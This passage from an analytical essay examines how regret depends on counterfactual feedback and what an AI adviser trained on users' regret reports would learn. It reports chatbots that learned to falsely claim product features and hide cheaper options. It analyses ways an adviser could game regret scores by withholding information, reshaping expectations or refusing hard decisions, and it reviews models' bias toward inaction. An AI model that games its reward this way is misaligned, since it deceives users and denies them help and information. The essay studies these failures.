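Both effects favor recommendations that people will follow. Suppose a failure brings 5.6 points of regret to someone who followed the advice and 7.7 to someone who refused it, the figures for the careful and careless mothers in the first row of the table. If 90% of accountants would follow advice to stay but only 50% would follow advice to leave, the average regret after a failure would be about 5.8 with the first recommendation and 6.7 with the second. Even if both choices failed equally often, the adviser would score better by recommending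 what most users were already willing to do, so its advice would match how cautious or bold they were.

Advice could also lower regret by making users feel that the decision wasn't theirs. *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead, 1998) found that people felt more regret over an outcome they had chosen, and more disappointment over one that a computer had assigned. Advice probably has a weaker effect, because a user can refuse it. But a user who receives very forceful advice may feel she had little choice, and report disappointment instead of regret if the outcome is bad. A developer who measured only regret would then record an improvement, even though the user had lost just as much.

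## How regret depends on what people learn about the options they gave up

A user can also lose a great deal and report no regret because she never finds out what she missed. This can happen to the accountant if she stays. She may hear whether the start-up survived, but she won't know whether she would have enjoyed the work or been good at it. If she leaves, she can guess much better how staying would have gone, and former colleagues can tell her about this year's bonus.

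Counterfactual feedback is information about how a rejected option would have turned out. In *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making*, Zeelenberg (1999) reviewed research on gambles and consumer choices and concluded that regret after a decision depends largely on whether people get this feedback.

Missing feedback doesn't always favor the default. An investor can look up the shares she didn't buy as easily as the ones she sold. A couple who keep renting can see what the house they nearly bought would sell for now. Whether or not a patient takes a drug, she never learns how she would have done had she chosen otherwise.

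### Choosing the gamble whose result you will hear

*Consequences of regret aversion* (Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people choose differently when they expect to learn how the option they rejected turned out. Participants chose between a safe gamble and a risky one that were about equally attractive, so that even a weak preference for avoiding regret could tip the choice. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also learn the risky gamble's result if they rejected it, and others would learn the safe gamble's result if they rejected that one.

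Suppose the safe gamble offers a 70% chance of $3 and the risky one a 30% chance of $7, with separate draws. Both are worth $2.10 on average. If we define regret as the money a person learns she missed, her average regret depends entirely on the feedback.

| Gamble whose result she always learns | Average regret if she picks the safe gamble | Average regret if she picks the risky gamble |
|---|---|---|
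| Risky | $1.47 | $0 |
| Safe | $0 | $1.47 |

If someone choosing between two gambles will learn the result of one of them either way, she can avoid regret by picking that one, because she then learns nothing about the other. Participants in a 1996 study were more likely to choose the risky gamble when they would learn its result whatever they chose.

*The effects of anticipated regret on risk preferences* (Tochkov, 2009) used the same design with 108 psychology students who liked to gamble. They chose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, and both gambles in a pair had the same average payoff. A questionnaire separated social gamblers from those with signs of a gambling problem.

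| | Chose the risky gamble when they would always learn its result | Chose the risky gamble when they would always learn the safe gamble's result |
|---|---|---|
| Social gamblers | 64.7% | 41.6% |
| Problem gamblers | 66.3% | 47.2% |

The feedback moved social gamblers by 23 percentage points, from choosing mostly safe gambles to choosing mostly risky ones. Regret aversion can therefore produce risk seeking, and here it can do so without regret theory's requirement that large regrets count disproportionately. Tochkov had no comparison group that would learn only the outcome of the gamble they chose, so the figures don't show how much of the gap came from people moving toward risk and how much from moving away from it.

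The pattern extends beyond gambles. Inman and Zeelenberg found that consumers chose a risky option more often when they expected to hear how it turned out, and less often when they expected to hear about the less risky one. The effect was larger when switching afterwards would cost more. *Consequences of Regret Aversion 2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) found that expecting to learn about forgone outcomes could also make people take more risk in investments and in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses, so a low offer is the risky choice.

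### Regret over what people can only guess

Someone who never hears about the rejected option can still imagine it. In *Regret in Games*, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) define regret as the gap between what a person got and what she believes she would have got from her best alternative, given everything she has learned by the end. If the accountant stays and hears nothing, she can still compare her 50 points with the 64 that leaving was worth on average, and feel 14 points of regret. If she always heard how the start-up did, she would average the full 30 points of formal regret. Not hearing cuts her regret by about half in this model but doesn't remove it, so the earlier assumption that she regrets nothing she doesn't learn about was extreme.

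Battigalli and colleagues also show that missing feedback can make regret affect a choice it otherwise wouldn't. For example, a person might choose between a sure $1 and a 60% chance of $2. If she will learn the gamble's result either way, proportional regret doesn't change her choice, as in regret theory, and she takes the gamble. If she won't learn the result after taking the sure $1, she takes the $1 when a dollar of regret bothers her more than losing a dollar.

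Other people can exploit the way regret depends on what someone will learn. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, an agency makes Bob a job offer that is about to expire, and he asks for more time. The chance that he could get a better offer elsewhere is between 75% and 86%. If the agency refuses, he must decide at once. He turns the job down if he cares enough about regret and would later learn whether the better offer existed, perhaps from a friend who works there. He accepts if he would never learn. An agency that understands Bob therefore gives him more time if he would find out, and refuses if he would not. The example is theoretical, and they have no data on real people, but anyone who controls what people find out later, including an AI adviser, is in a similar position to the agency.

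### Lotteries that tell people what they missed

In the Dutch postcode lottery, people who never bought a ticket can learn that they would have won. The organizers draw a postcode, and everyone who lives there and has a ticket wins. Residents without a ticket find out that their postcode was drawn and their neighbors won. As Tochkov recounts, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, found that people who expected more regret at discovering a neighbor's win were more inclined to play. Anticipated regret in this case is a reason to depart from the default, which is not buying a ticket.

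Players can create the same trap for themselves by always using the same numbers. For *Locked into gambling*, Wolfson and Briggs asked 485 people about a new midweek draw in England's National Lottery, a week before it began. According to Tochkov, 38% of them, and 54% of those who regularly played the same numbers, were willing to buy tickets because they expected to regret not playing if their numbers came up.

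In these surveys, people who want to play may just cite regret as their reason. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, instead ran experiments in which they gave people a lottery ticket and offered a bonus for swapping it for another. Many refused. More people swapped when the ticket came in a sealed envelope, because they could never find out that the ticket they gave away had won. More also swapped when the researchers increased the regret people might feel over not swapping. So what people expected to learn could push them toward keeping the ticket or toward giving it up.

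Policymakers have tried to use the same mechanism to encourage healthy or helpful behavior. In a regret lottery, the organizers draw winners from everyone but pay only those who did what was asked, such as taking a medicine. Winners who didn't do it learn what they would have received. *A test of financial incentives to improve warfarin adherence* (Volpp, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2008) reports two studies that gave patients on a drug against blood clots a lottery and a reminder system. The patients missed far fewer doses than earlier patients had, but the studies were small and couldn't separate the effects of the money, the reminders and the regret. After the lottery ended, control of the patients' clotting returned almost to its earlier level.

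A much larger study better isolates the effect of telling people what they missed. In *Improving Longitudinal Survey Participation Among Internal Medicine Residents*, Chaiyachati, Roy and colleagues (2019) sent 6,228 trainee doctors a survey every two weeks and picked some of them in advance to win a gift card of $25 or $100. Trainees who had ignored the survey and then learned what they would have won became about 4% more likely to answer the next one. Winning a prize had about the same effect on those who had answered. The message may have worked by causing regret, but it also reminded people of the survey and showed them that the prizes were real.

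Results with vaccination were less encouraging. In 2021, Philadelphia drew names from a list of its adult residents and offered prizes of up to $50,000 to those who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In *A Citywide Experiment Testing the Impact of Geographically Targeted, High-Pay-Off Vaccine Lotteries*, Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues randomly chose three areas with low vaccination rates and gave their residents roughly 60 to 100 times the usual chance of winning. They found no benefit. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Vaccine Lotteries Work* quotes Milkman's best guess that the lottery as a whole produced about one extra vaccination for every $15 spent, though she wasn't sure it had raised vaccinations at all. The experiment varied the odds, and everyone in the city faced the possibility of regret, so it is better evidence on the effect of higher odds than on the effect of counterfactual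 feedback.

In *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) directly compared a standard lottery with a regret lottery. They ran 30 draws with each group of students in Pittsburgh and asked how much money they would give up to enter. In the standard lottery, students received a ticket only if they entered. In the regret lottery, each student had a printed ticket from the start and could see whether it would have won. Entering was worth $0.61 on average in both lotteries. Half of the 320 students named one amount for all 30 draws, and the others could change theirs after every draw.

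| Amount students would give up to enter, as a share of what entering was worth | Standard lottery | Regret lottery |
|---|---|---|
| One amount for all 30 draws | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| First amount, when they could change it later | 92.3% | 81.3% |

When students had to commit, the possibility of regret seemed to make the lottery slightly more attractive, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they could adjust, it made the lottery less attractive. Araujo and colleagues explain that students had to enter the standard lottery to learn how it tended to go, but they could sit out the regret lottery and watch. A version in which five students shared a ticket, like neighbors in the postcode lottery, did no better. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons online with 981 people, the difference between the two lotteries disappeared. They suspect that the online participants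 were not attentive enough.

Expected feedback therefore changes choices fairly reliably when researchers present two well-matched gambles side by side and draw attention to what people will learn. In other settings, its effect is small or hard to detect. Someone who consults an adviser every week is also more like the students who could adjust than the ones who had to commit, and may treat feedback on rejected options as information instead of a threat.

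### Which alternatives come to mind

People can know how every option turned out and still regret passing up only the one they notice. In *What You See Is What You Regret*, Kate Petrova and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick one of 36 options, then varied which of the others stood out. In two studies, with 52 and 98 participants, people bet on a number in a game like roulette. On some rounds, a banner listed 1 to 16 "hot" numbers that were supposedly lucky. In a third study, 48 people chose a block to mine for emeralds worth $0.25 each. On some rounds, they first had to pick 1 to 16 blocks to consider more carefully.

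After each loss, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their own option and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one. Petrova and colleagues measured the effect of highlighting by comparing rounds without a banner to rounds in which a highlighted number won and the participant had picked something else.

| Difference in regret, in points out of 100 | Roulette, 52 people | Roulette, 98 people | Mining, 48 people |
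|---|---|---|---|
| With some options highlighted or considered first, compared with none | +5.5 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| For each extra option in that set | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Not choosing the winner, compared with choosing the loser | +15.7 | +10.8 | +7.5 |

Highlighting raised both kinds of regret, although in the smallest roulette study the range of plausible values for the increase (−0.8 to 11.8) includes zero. Regret was lower when more options were highlighted. In the same study, it was about 12 points lower with a banner of 16 numbers than with a banner of 2. Petrova and colleagues think that people shown a long list pay too little attention to any single missed option to regret it much.

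The roulette results could also reflect participants' odds of winning. In the first study, whenever a banner appeared, the winning number was on it, so a participant who trusted the banner had a one-in-two chance with two hot numbers but only a one-in-sixteen chance with sixteen. People may reasonably regret missing a better chance more. The mining game mostly rules out this explanation, because people picked the blocks themselves and their picks didn't affect where the emeralds were. The pattern was the same, and considering blocks first raised regret over not choosing the winner by about 6 points more than it raised regret over choosing the loser.

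In all three studies, people regretted missing the winner more than picking the loser. This doesn't contradict the action effect, though it may seem to, because everyone in these games had to act. Nobody could keep what they had, as Paul could with his shares, so the studies compare two ways of looking back on the same act. Participants also answered questions about both regrets after each loss, which may have exaggerated the difference.

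These were games of chance played for pennies, with 36 options that differed only in their number or position, whereas the accountant has a few options that differ in many ways, and reasons for preferring one of them. Evidence from daily life points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues studied social media use and found that people felt more regret about sessions that came straight after using a work app and about sessions at night, when they could have been sleeping. They conclude that regret depends on what scrolling displaces and how salient that alternative is. However, people may have regretted the night sessions more because losing sleep did them more harm.

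### An adviser that controls the comparison

An AI adviser chooses which options to mention before a user decides, and it may also choose what to tell her afterwards. Suppose two accountants stay in their jobs, and the start-ups they turned down succeed. Each has missed out on 50 points. One accountant's adviser tells her the news and the other's doesn't. If the accountants report regret as Battigalli and colleagues model it, the one who hears the news reports 50 points of regret and the other reports 14. A developer who compared the scores would prefer the silent adviser, though the two gave the same advice and the accountants ended up equally well off.

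What the adviser mentions beforehand could have a similar effect. If the start-up is the only alternative they discuss, the accountant will easily recall it when it succeeds. If the adviser lists it among 15 other careers, she may feel less regret about passing it up, provided that the dilution in the mining game also occurs with careers. But the longer list would also make it harder for her to choose well. Reb and Connolly found that careful decisions reduce regret, while the miners regretted their losses more after considering several blocks. This may be because the mothers who consulted doctors gained reasons for their choice, which the miners did not. An adviser that lists alternatives without helping the user weigh them could leave her with more to regret without improving her decision.

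An adviser can also change the user's decision by telling her in advance what she will find out later. Promising to report on the start-up whatever she decides gives her a reason to join, as the 1996 experiments suggest, while offering no such report makes staying more comfortable.

The wording of the developer's survey also affects how much regret people report. "How much do you regret staying?" and "How much do you regret not joining the start-up?" are about the same decision, but in the three studies by Petrova and colleagues, answers to the equivalent questions differed by 7.5 to 15.7 points. A developer who changed the question between two versions of an adviser could easily mistake this difference for a change in the quality of its advice.

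Keeping quiet about missed opportunities would also deprive users of information they act on. When students in the regret lottery sat out a draw and saw that their ticket would have won, they raised the amount they would give up to enter the next one by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points when it would have lost. The students had little to learn from a missed win, because each draw was independent of the last. But an accountant who has turned down three start-ups that all succeeded may have misjudged her chances each time, and she can't correct the mistake unless she finds out how they did.

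## What an AI trained on users' regret reports would learn to recommend

An AI trained on users' regret reports can't correct bad advice unless somebody finds out how the alternative turned out and reports it. What it learns depends on who reports regret, when they report it and how the developer scores their answers. Under plausible assumptions, it would tell people to stay in jobs they should leave, but a different scoring rule would lead it to recommend dangerous gambles.

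The predictions come from arithmetic and from experiments with related kinds of feedback. None of the experiments described here trained an adviser on users' regret.

### The training loop

Training would repeat six steps, and at each step the reward can part from welfare.

1. The adviser recommends an option. It also chooses which other options to mention and how to describe them, which affects what the user can later regret.
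2. The user decides. She may ignore the advice, so the adviser can get credit or blame for a choice it argued against.
3. The outcome arrives. She sees how her own choice turned out, but often not how the alternative would have.
4. The developer asks how much she regrets her decision. Anything that happens after the survey goes uncounted, and so does anyone who doesn't reply.
5. The developer turns her answer into a reward, with higher scores for less regret. A yes-or-no question loses the size of the regret.
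6. The developer updates the adviser so that it gives high-scoring advice more often. The update also affects people whose circumstances differ from those of the people who replied.

Many people say they follow an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. If an AI adviser became more cautious, many of its users would probably make more cautious decisions.

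The same study found no lasting difference in well-being between the two groups, so one conversation may have only a slight effect on later survey answers. But a developer can average over many users. About 80 reports from people who kept the status quo and 80 from people who changed it would usually be enough to detect the difference in regret that Han and colleagues found, and the developer of a popular chatbot could collect many thousands.

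The date of the survey can favor boldness as well as caution. If the start-up runs out of money in its second year, a developer who asks after one year will hear from a contented employee. *RLHS*, the paper on rating advice in hindsight, includes a proof that the limit on a follow-up's error shrinks by a constant factor with each further period the evaluator observes. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, a follow-up after one year could miss up to 90% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice, and one after ten years could miss up to 35%.

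Some follow-up systems would also rarely reach people who did nothing. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, and again when a related email arrives. Someone who asked about holiday destinations might see the second questionnaire when she opens her booking confirmation. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They lowered their trust rating for 32 of these conversations and raised it for 8. With eight people this is only exploratory, but it suggests that delayed ratings contain information that immediate ones lack. However, someone who decides not to travel gets no booking confirmation, so a developer who measured regret this way would hear mainly from people who acted.

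Developers also have to decide how to score users who don't reply. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions and is scored in a way that treats silence as unclear instead of as approval. This choice could matter a great deal for regret, because regretful customers tend to change providers without complaining. If the developer counted silence as no regret, the adviser would get perfect scores from users who left because of its advice.

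### When staying scores better than switching

Suppose another accountant has a job worth 50 points and an offer from a different firm. The new job would be worth 80 if it suits her and 20 if it doesn't.

| | New job suits her (60%) | New job doesn't suit her (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if she switches | 80 | 20 | 56 |
| Value if she stays | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Formal regret if she switches | 0 | 30 | 12 |
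| Formal regret if she stays | 30 | 0 | 18 |

If all users learned how both jobs would have gone and reported their formal regret exactly, the adviser would see averages of 12 and 18 and rightly recommend switching.

Now suppose that users multiply their regret by w when it follows from switching. Suppose also that only a share q of those who stay learn what they missed, and that the others report no regret. The average report is then 12w after switching and 18q after staying, so the adviser favors staying whenever

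12w > 18q, or w/q > 1.5.

If w is 1 and q is 0.25, the averages are 12 and 4.5, and the adviser recommends staying. These users mind regret equally whether they acted or not, so missing feedback alone produces the wrong advice, as it did with the start-up.

How much the advice changes depends on the penalty that developers usually subtract from the reward when a model departs from its original behavior. In the standard method, which *RLHS* also uses, full optimization multiplies the odds of a recommendation by e^(reward gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the adviser initially recommended staying half the time, users always followed its advice, and β was 5 points. Training on complete reports would reduce the share of users it told to stay to 23%, while training on the incomplete reports would raise it to 82%.

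A better job offer could still overcome the tilt. If p is the chance that the new job suits her, switching is better for her on average when p exceeds 50%, but it produces less reported regret only when p exceeds w/(w + q). The table gives this threshold for three weights. The weights 0.6 and 1.6 are the ratios of the students' ratings of the two soccer coaches after a defeat and after a win, so they are rough illustrations.

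| Weight on regret after switching | All who stay learn what they missed | Half do | A quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (things had been going badly) | 38% | 55% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1.6 (things had been going well) | 62% | 76% | 86% |

With equal weights and a quarter of stayers finding out what they missed, the adviser would tell her to stay even if the new job had a 79% chance of suiting her. Switching would then be worth 67 points on average, 17 more than staying. Over the range in the table, missing feedback moves the threshold further than the user's history does. The two can also offset each other. With full feedback, the adviser would tell an unhappy user to switch at a 40% chance, even though staying would be better on average. If only half of stayers found out what they missed, her threshold would be 55%, close to the correct one.

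The model by Battigalli and colleagues implies that people who stay and hear nothing still regret the 6 points by which switching was better on average. If so, the tilt is smaller. With q at 0.25, the average report after staying would be 9 instead of 4.5, which is still below 12, so the adviser would still recommend staying. It would recommend switching once half of those who stayed found out, instead of two thirds.

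Training on regret reports can also favor a change. Someone who sells her house and moves abroad may never learn what the house is worth now, while someone who keeps hers can easily see what she could have bought with the money. If sellers therefore report less regret than keepers, an AI trained on their reports could learn to recommend selling.

### Counting regrets and measuring them

Suppose the developer asks users only whether they regret their decision, and users say yes if they end up worse off than they would have by doing nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0.

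| | Possible results | Average result | Share who regret it | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90% chance of +2, 10% chance of −50 | −3.2 | 10% | 5 |
| Option B | 45% chance of +100, 55% chance of −5 | +42.25 | 55% | 2.75 |

An adviser rewarded for fewer regrets would recommend option A over option B, even though A loses on average and B gains a great deal. Option A is like going without home insurance, which saves a little money in most years and is ruinous in a few. A's possible results are closer together than B's, so A would count as the low-variance option even though only A can lose someone 50 points. Counting regrets could therefore produce dangerous advice that looks cautious.

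Asking people how much they regret their decision ranks the two options correctly, but regret reports still leave out gains. A user who gained 100 points and one who gained 2 both report no regret. If the prize in option B were 5 points instead of 100, average regret would still be 2.75, even though users who chose it would now lose points on average. Only people who had passed up option B and knew what they would have won could tell the developer about the larger prize.

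Many developers train on people's choices between two answers instead of collecting scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data leave out something that affects these choices, the usual method ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking doesn't account for how much people care about the difference.

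In one example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority benefit slightly, while poorer applicants lose information they need to afford college.

Luck can have the same effect as missing information about income. Suppose the developer repeatedly pairs a user who chose option A with one who chose option B, and records whose result was better. A wins 49.5% of the comparisons, those in which it pays 2 and B loses 5. If B's chance of winning 100 fell from 45% to 44%, A would win a majority and the trained adviser would recommend it, even though B would still be worth 41 points on average. Comparing regret instead of results would favor A even at 45%, because the user who chose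 A would have less regret in 49.5% of pairs and the user who chose B in only 10%, with the rest tied at zero.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value such comparisons can lose when users want different things. Suppose each user makes one comparison and, more than 99% of the time, would pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. For some populations, no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value. The methods most developers use can do much worse. These are worst cases, and ordinary groups of users may lose far less.

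### Rating advice in hindsight

*RLHS* is the closest experiment to regret training. Its chatbots advise customers in a simulated online store. Each customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and prefers the cheapest item that has it. The chatbot can see a list of features for three items, but the customer has to ask about them. She can then buy one of the items or none.

A large AI model played the customers. It talked to two stores' chatbots, decided what to buy, and picked the store whose service was more satisfactory. In one version of the training, it compared the stores right after the conversations, while in the other it first learned how its purchases had turned out. The researchers trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons of each kind.

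The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. A suitable item scored up to 1, with a lower score if the customer paid more than necessary. One chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised average true utility to 0.18.

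The first chatbot had learned to make things up. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, measured how often such chatbots claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, training on immediate satisfaction raised the rate of these claims from 12% to 68%. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 21% to 85%. Tests of the model's internal estimates suggested that it could still largely tell what was true. This supports premise 3, since even a small model learned to exploit a flaw in its reward.

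*RLHS* also tested its chatbots on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Half of the participants consulted a chatbot from one kind of training and half from the other. They decided whether to buy and then rated their satisfaction. Buyers next learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated their satisfaction again. The buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and a return counted as regret.

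| | Chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Hindsight clearly improved the advice here. People were about as satisfied at first, much more satisfied later, and better off by the researchers' measure. But the training reward was satisfaction after simulated outcomes, and the researchers measured regret only afterwards. The evaluator also compared two stores, so it had a chance to notice if one chatbot talked it out of a good purchase and the other didn't. An accountant who reports her regret has no second adviser for comparison.

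The measure of regret could also have missed excessive caution, because people who bought nothing received no further information and had nothing to return. An adviser that persuaded every participant to buy nothing would have had no returns and a true utility of 0. It would have scored better than the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction on both measures, and better than the hindsight-trained one on regret. The lower regret rate is convincing evidence of better advice only because true utility also rose.

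The chatbots in this experiment erred mainly by overselling, and hindsight corrected that. Hindsight might not correct an adviser that was too cautious, because a customer who turns down a good television may not find out that it was good, while one who buys a bad television soon learns that it is bad.

Later work relies more on delayed outcomes but does not train on regret. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes contacting willing users days or weeks later. Developers would at first use the answers to evaluate their models, and would train on them only where research had validated the measures.

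*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained an open model in simulated businesses, where a decision's effects can take weeks to appear. A developer can restart a simulated business from the same day and see what a different decision would have led to. Real users lack this full feedback, but a simulated business has no users who could report regret.

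*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses formal regret to test whether chatbots know when to ask a clarifying question and when to answer. It compares the value of each conversation with the value that a reference strategy would have achieved. A chatbot that never commits to an answer can score badly on this test because the comparison counts the value it failed to provide, though it might score well if its developer only asked users what they regretted.

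### Lowering reports without helping anyone

An adviser could also reduce reported regret without improving anyone's decisions. Researchers have seen a trained chatbot hide better alternatives, but we can only infer that regret training would teach an adviser the other methods below.

*RLHS* describes a customer who wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A costs $950 and option B costs $770, and both have adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot tells the customer that only option A has them, so the customer buys it. Because the racks do adjust, the customer has no obvious reason to complain and never learns that they could have saved $180. The researchers attribute the failure to the limited hindsight in training, which didn't reveal the features of the items the customer hadn't bought. This single example shows that training can produce this behavior, but not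 how often it does.

Regret reports also miss harm when people still believe they chose well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In about 50 cases, users appeared to have adopted elaborate false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, that the chatbot had endorsed. Many seemed to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of adopted false beliefs were rated positively more often than average.

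Another group of about 50 users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm received fewer positive ratings than average. Regret can therefore reveal harm that users recognize, and training on it might reduce that harm. But Sharma and colleagues could only see regret that people expressed in the same conversation, and they didn't train a model on it. Training on regret would discourage an AI adviser from drafting messages that users soon wish they hadn't sent. It wouldn't encourage the adviser to correct a false belief that users never come to doubt, and correcting one after they had acted on it could lower the adviser's score.

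The adviser could also lower reported regret by changing what users expect. In the two-job example, it could convince someone who stays and hears nothing that the new job had only a 50% chance of suiting her. Switching would then look no better than staying, and she would have nothing to regret. The adviser could do this before she decides, when it would also affect her choice, or afterwards, when it would only affect her report.

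The adviser could also lower a user's expectations of the option she chooses. If it warns her that the new job will probably be dreadful, an average one may come as a relief. This mostly reduces disappointment rather than regret, but few people will distinguish the two in a survey. The study with 200 people offers some evidence against this worry. If the hindsight-trained chatbot had undersold its products, satisfaction should have risen once buyers learned the truth, but it hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. But buyers learned only whether the item had one required feature, so they had little chance to be pleasantly surprised.

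Finally, the adviser could decline to give a recommendation. Whether this lowers its regret score depends on which conversations the developer scores. Suppose half of users have easy decisions and later report an average of 4 points of regret, while the other half have hard decisions and report 12, for an overall average of 8. If the developer scores only conversations that contain a recommendation, the adviser can halve its average to 4 by refusing to advise on hard decisions. If the developer scores every conversation, refusing may not help the adviser, because users who decide without advice may feel more responsible for the outcome, and people tend to regret such outcomes more. Excluding conversations without advice would therefore teach the adviser to refuse when people most need help, even though it is reasonable not to blame the adviser for decisions it didn't advise on.

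## Whether today's AI advisers lean toward caution

No company is known to train a widely used AI assistant to minimize its users' regret, so research on existing assistants can't show what such training does. It can show how cautious these assistants already are and how many people act on their advice.

The result of training depends on where the model starts. In the earlier example with two jobs, the adviser initially told half of its users to stay. If it had started at 80%, training on complete regret reports would have left it telling 55% to stay instead of 23%. Training on incomplete reports would have left it at 95% instead of 82%. A cautious adviser could therefore keep giving most users the worse recommendation even if all of them learned what they had missed.

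Language models tend to favor inaction in moral dilemmas and safety in financial advice. But when users discuss personal problems, the models also tend to support what the user already wants to do, even if it is rash.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published four studies comparing the moral choices of language models with those of people (described in Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the first study, four models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken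 a moral rule.

One of the questions, similar to the accountant's, is whether someone should quit a job she hates but that helps a lot of people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing, as staying in the job does.

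*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, a preprint, repeated the comparison with 490 people in its second study. The study confirmed the stronger omission preference and found that, separately, every model except GPT-4o leaned toward answering "no". Rewording a question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. The researchers also adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked about both doing something and not doing it. People's "yes" and "no" answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

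These two tendencies can reinforce each other or cancel out. If the accountant asks "Should I leave my job?", both favor staying. If she asks "Should I stay?", the tendency to answer "no" favors leaving. People considering a change probably ask the first kind of question more often, so the tendency to answer "no" would usually add to the caution.

The last of the four studies compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version trained only to predict text showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should. The comparison supports this explanation for Llama, because all three versions were built from the same model,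 but it doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

Maier also argued that developers can't rely on people's ratings of answers to detect such biases. Someone who sees the answer to "Should I leave?" can't tell that the model would have contradicted itself if asked "Should I stay?" A user who reports her regret a year later can't tell either.

### Tests with the default reversed

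In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas, each pair describing the same situation with opposite defaults. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The friend will kill it only if the driver asks in one version, and unless the driver objects in the other. A model that neither asks nor objects lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second, so its answers follow the default rather than a view about what should happen to the deer.

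| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Seven of the eight models leaned toward inaction, though in each family the larger model did so less than the smaller one. The eighth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaned toward action.

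The percentages overstate how often this happens in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues expected hard choices to bring out the bias, so they picked pairs on which simulated moral philosophers from five traditions disagreed. The models chose inaction in both versions of these pairs 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on a random sample of all valid pairs. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" always means inaction.

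The strongest assistants of late 2026 are far more capable than these eight models and may be less biased. They often reason before answering, which seems to help. When Lee and colleagues told models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle first, the models chose inaction in both versions less often on average. But they chose action in both versions more often, so some of the bias had only changed direction. Asking a model to answer first and then argue against its answer increased the bias toward inaction.

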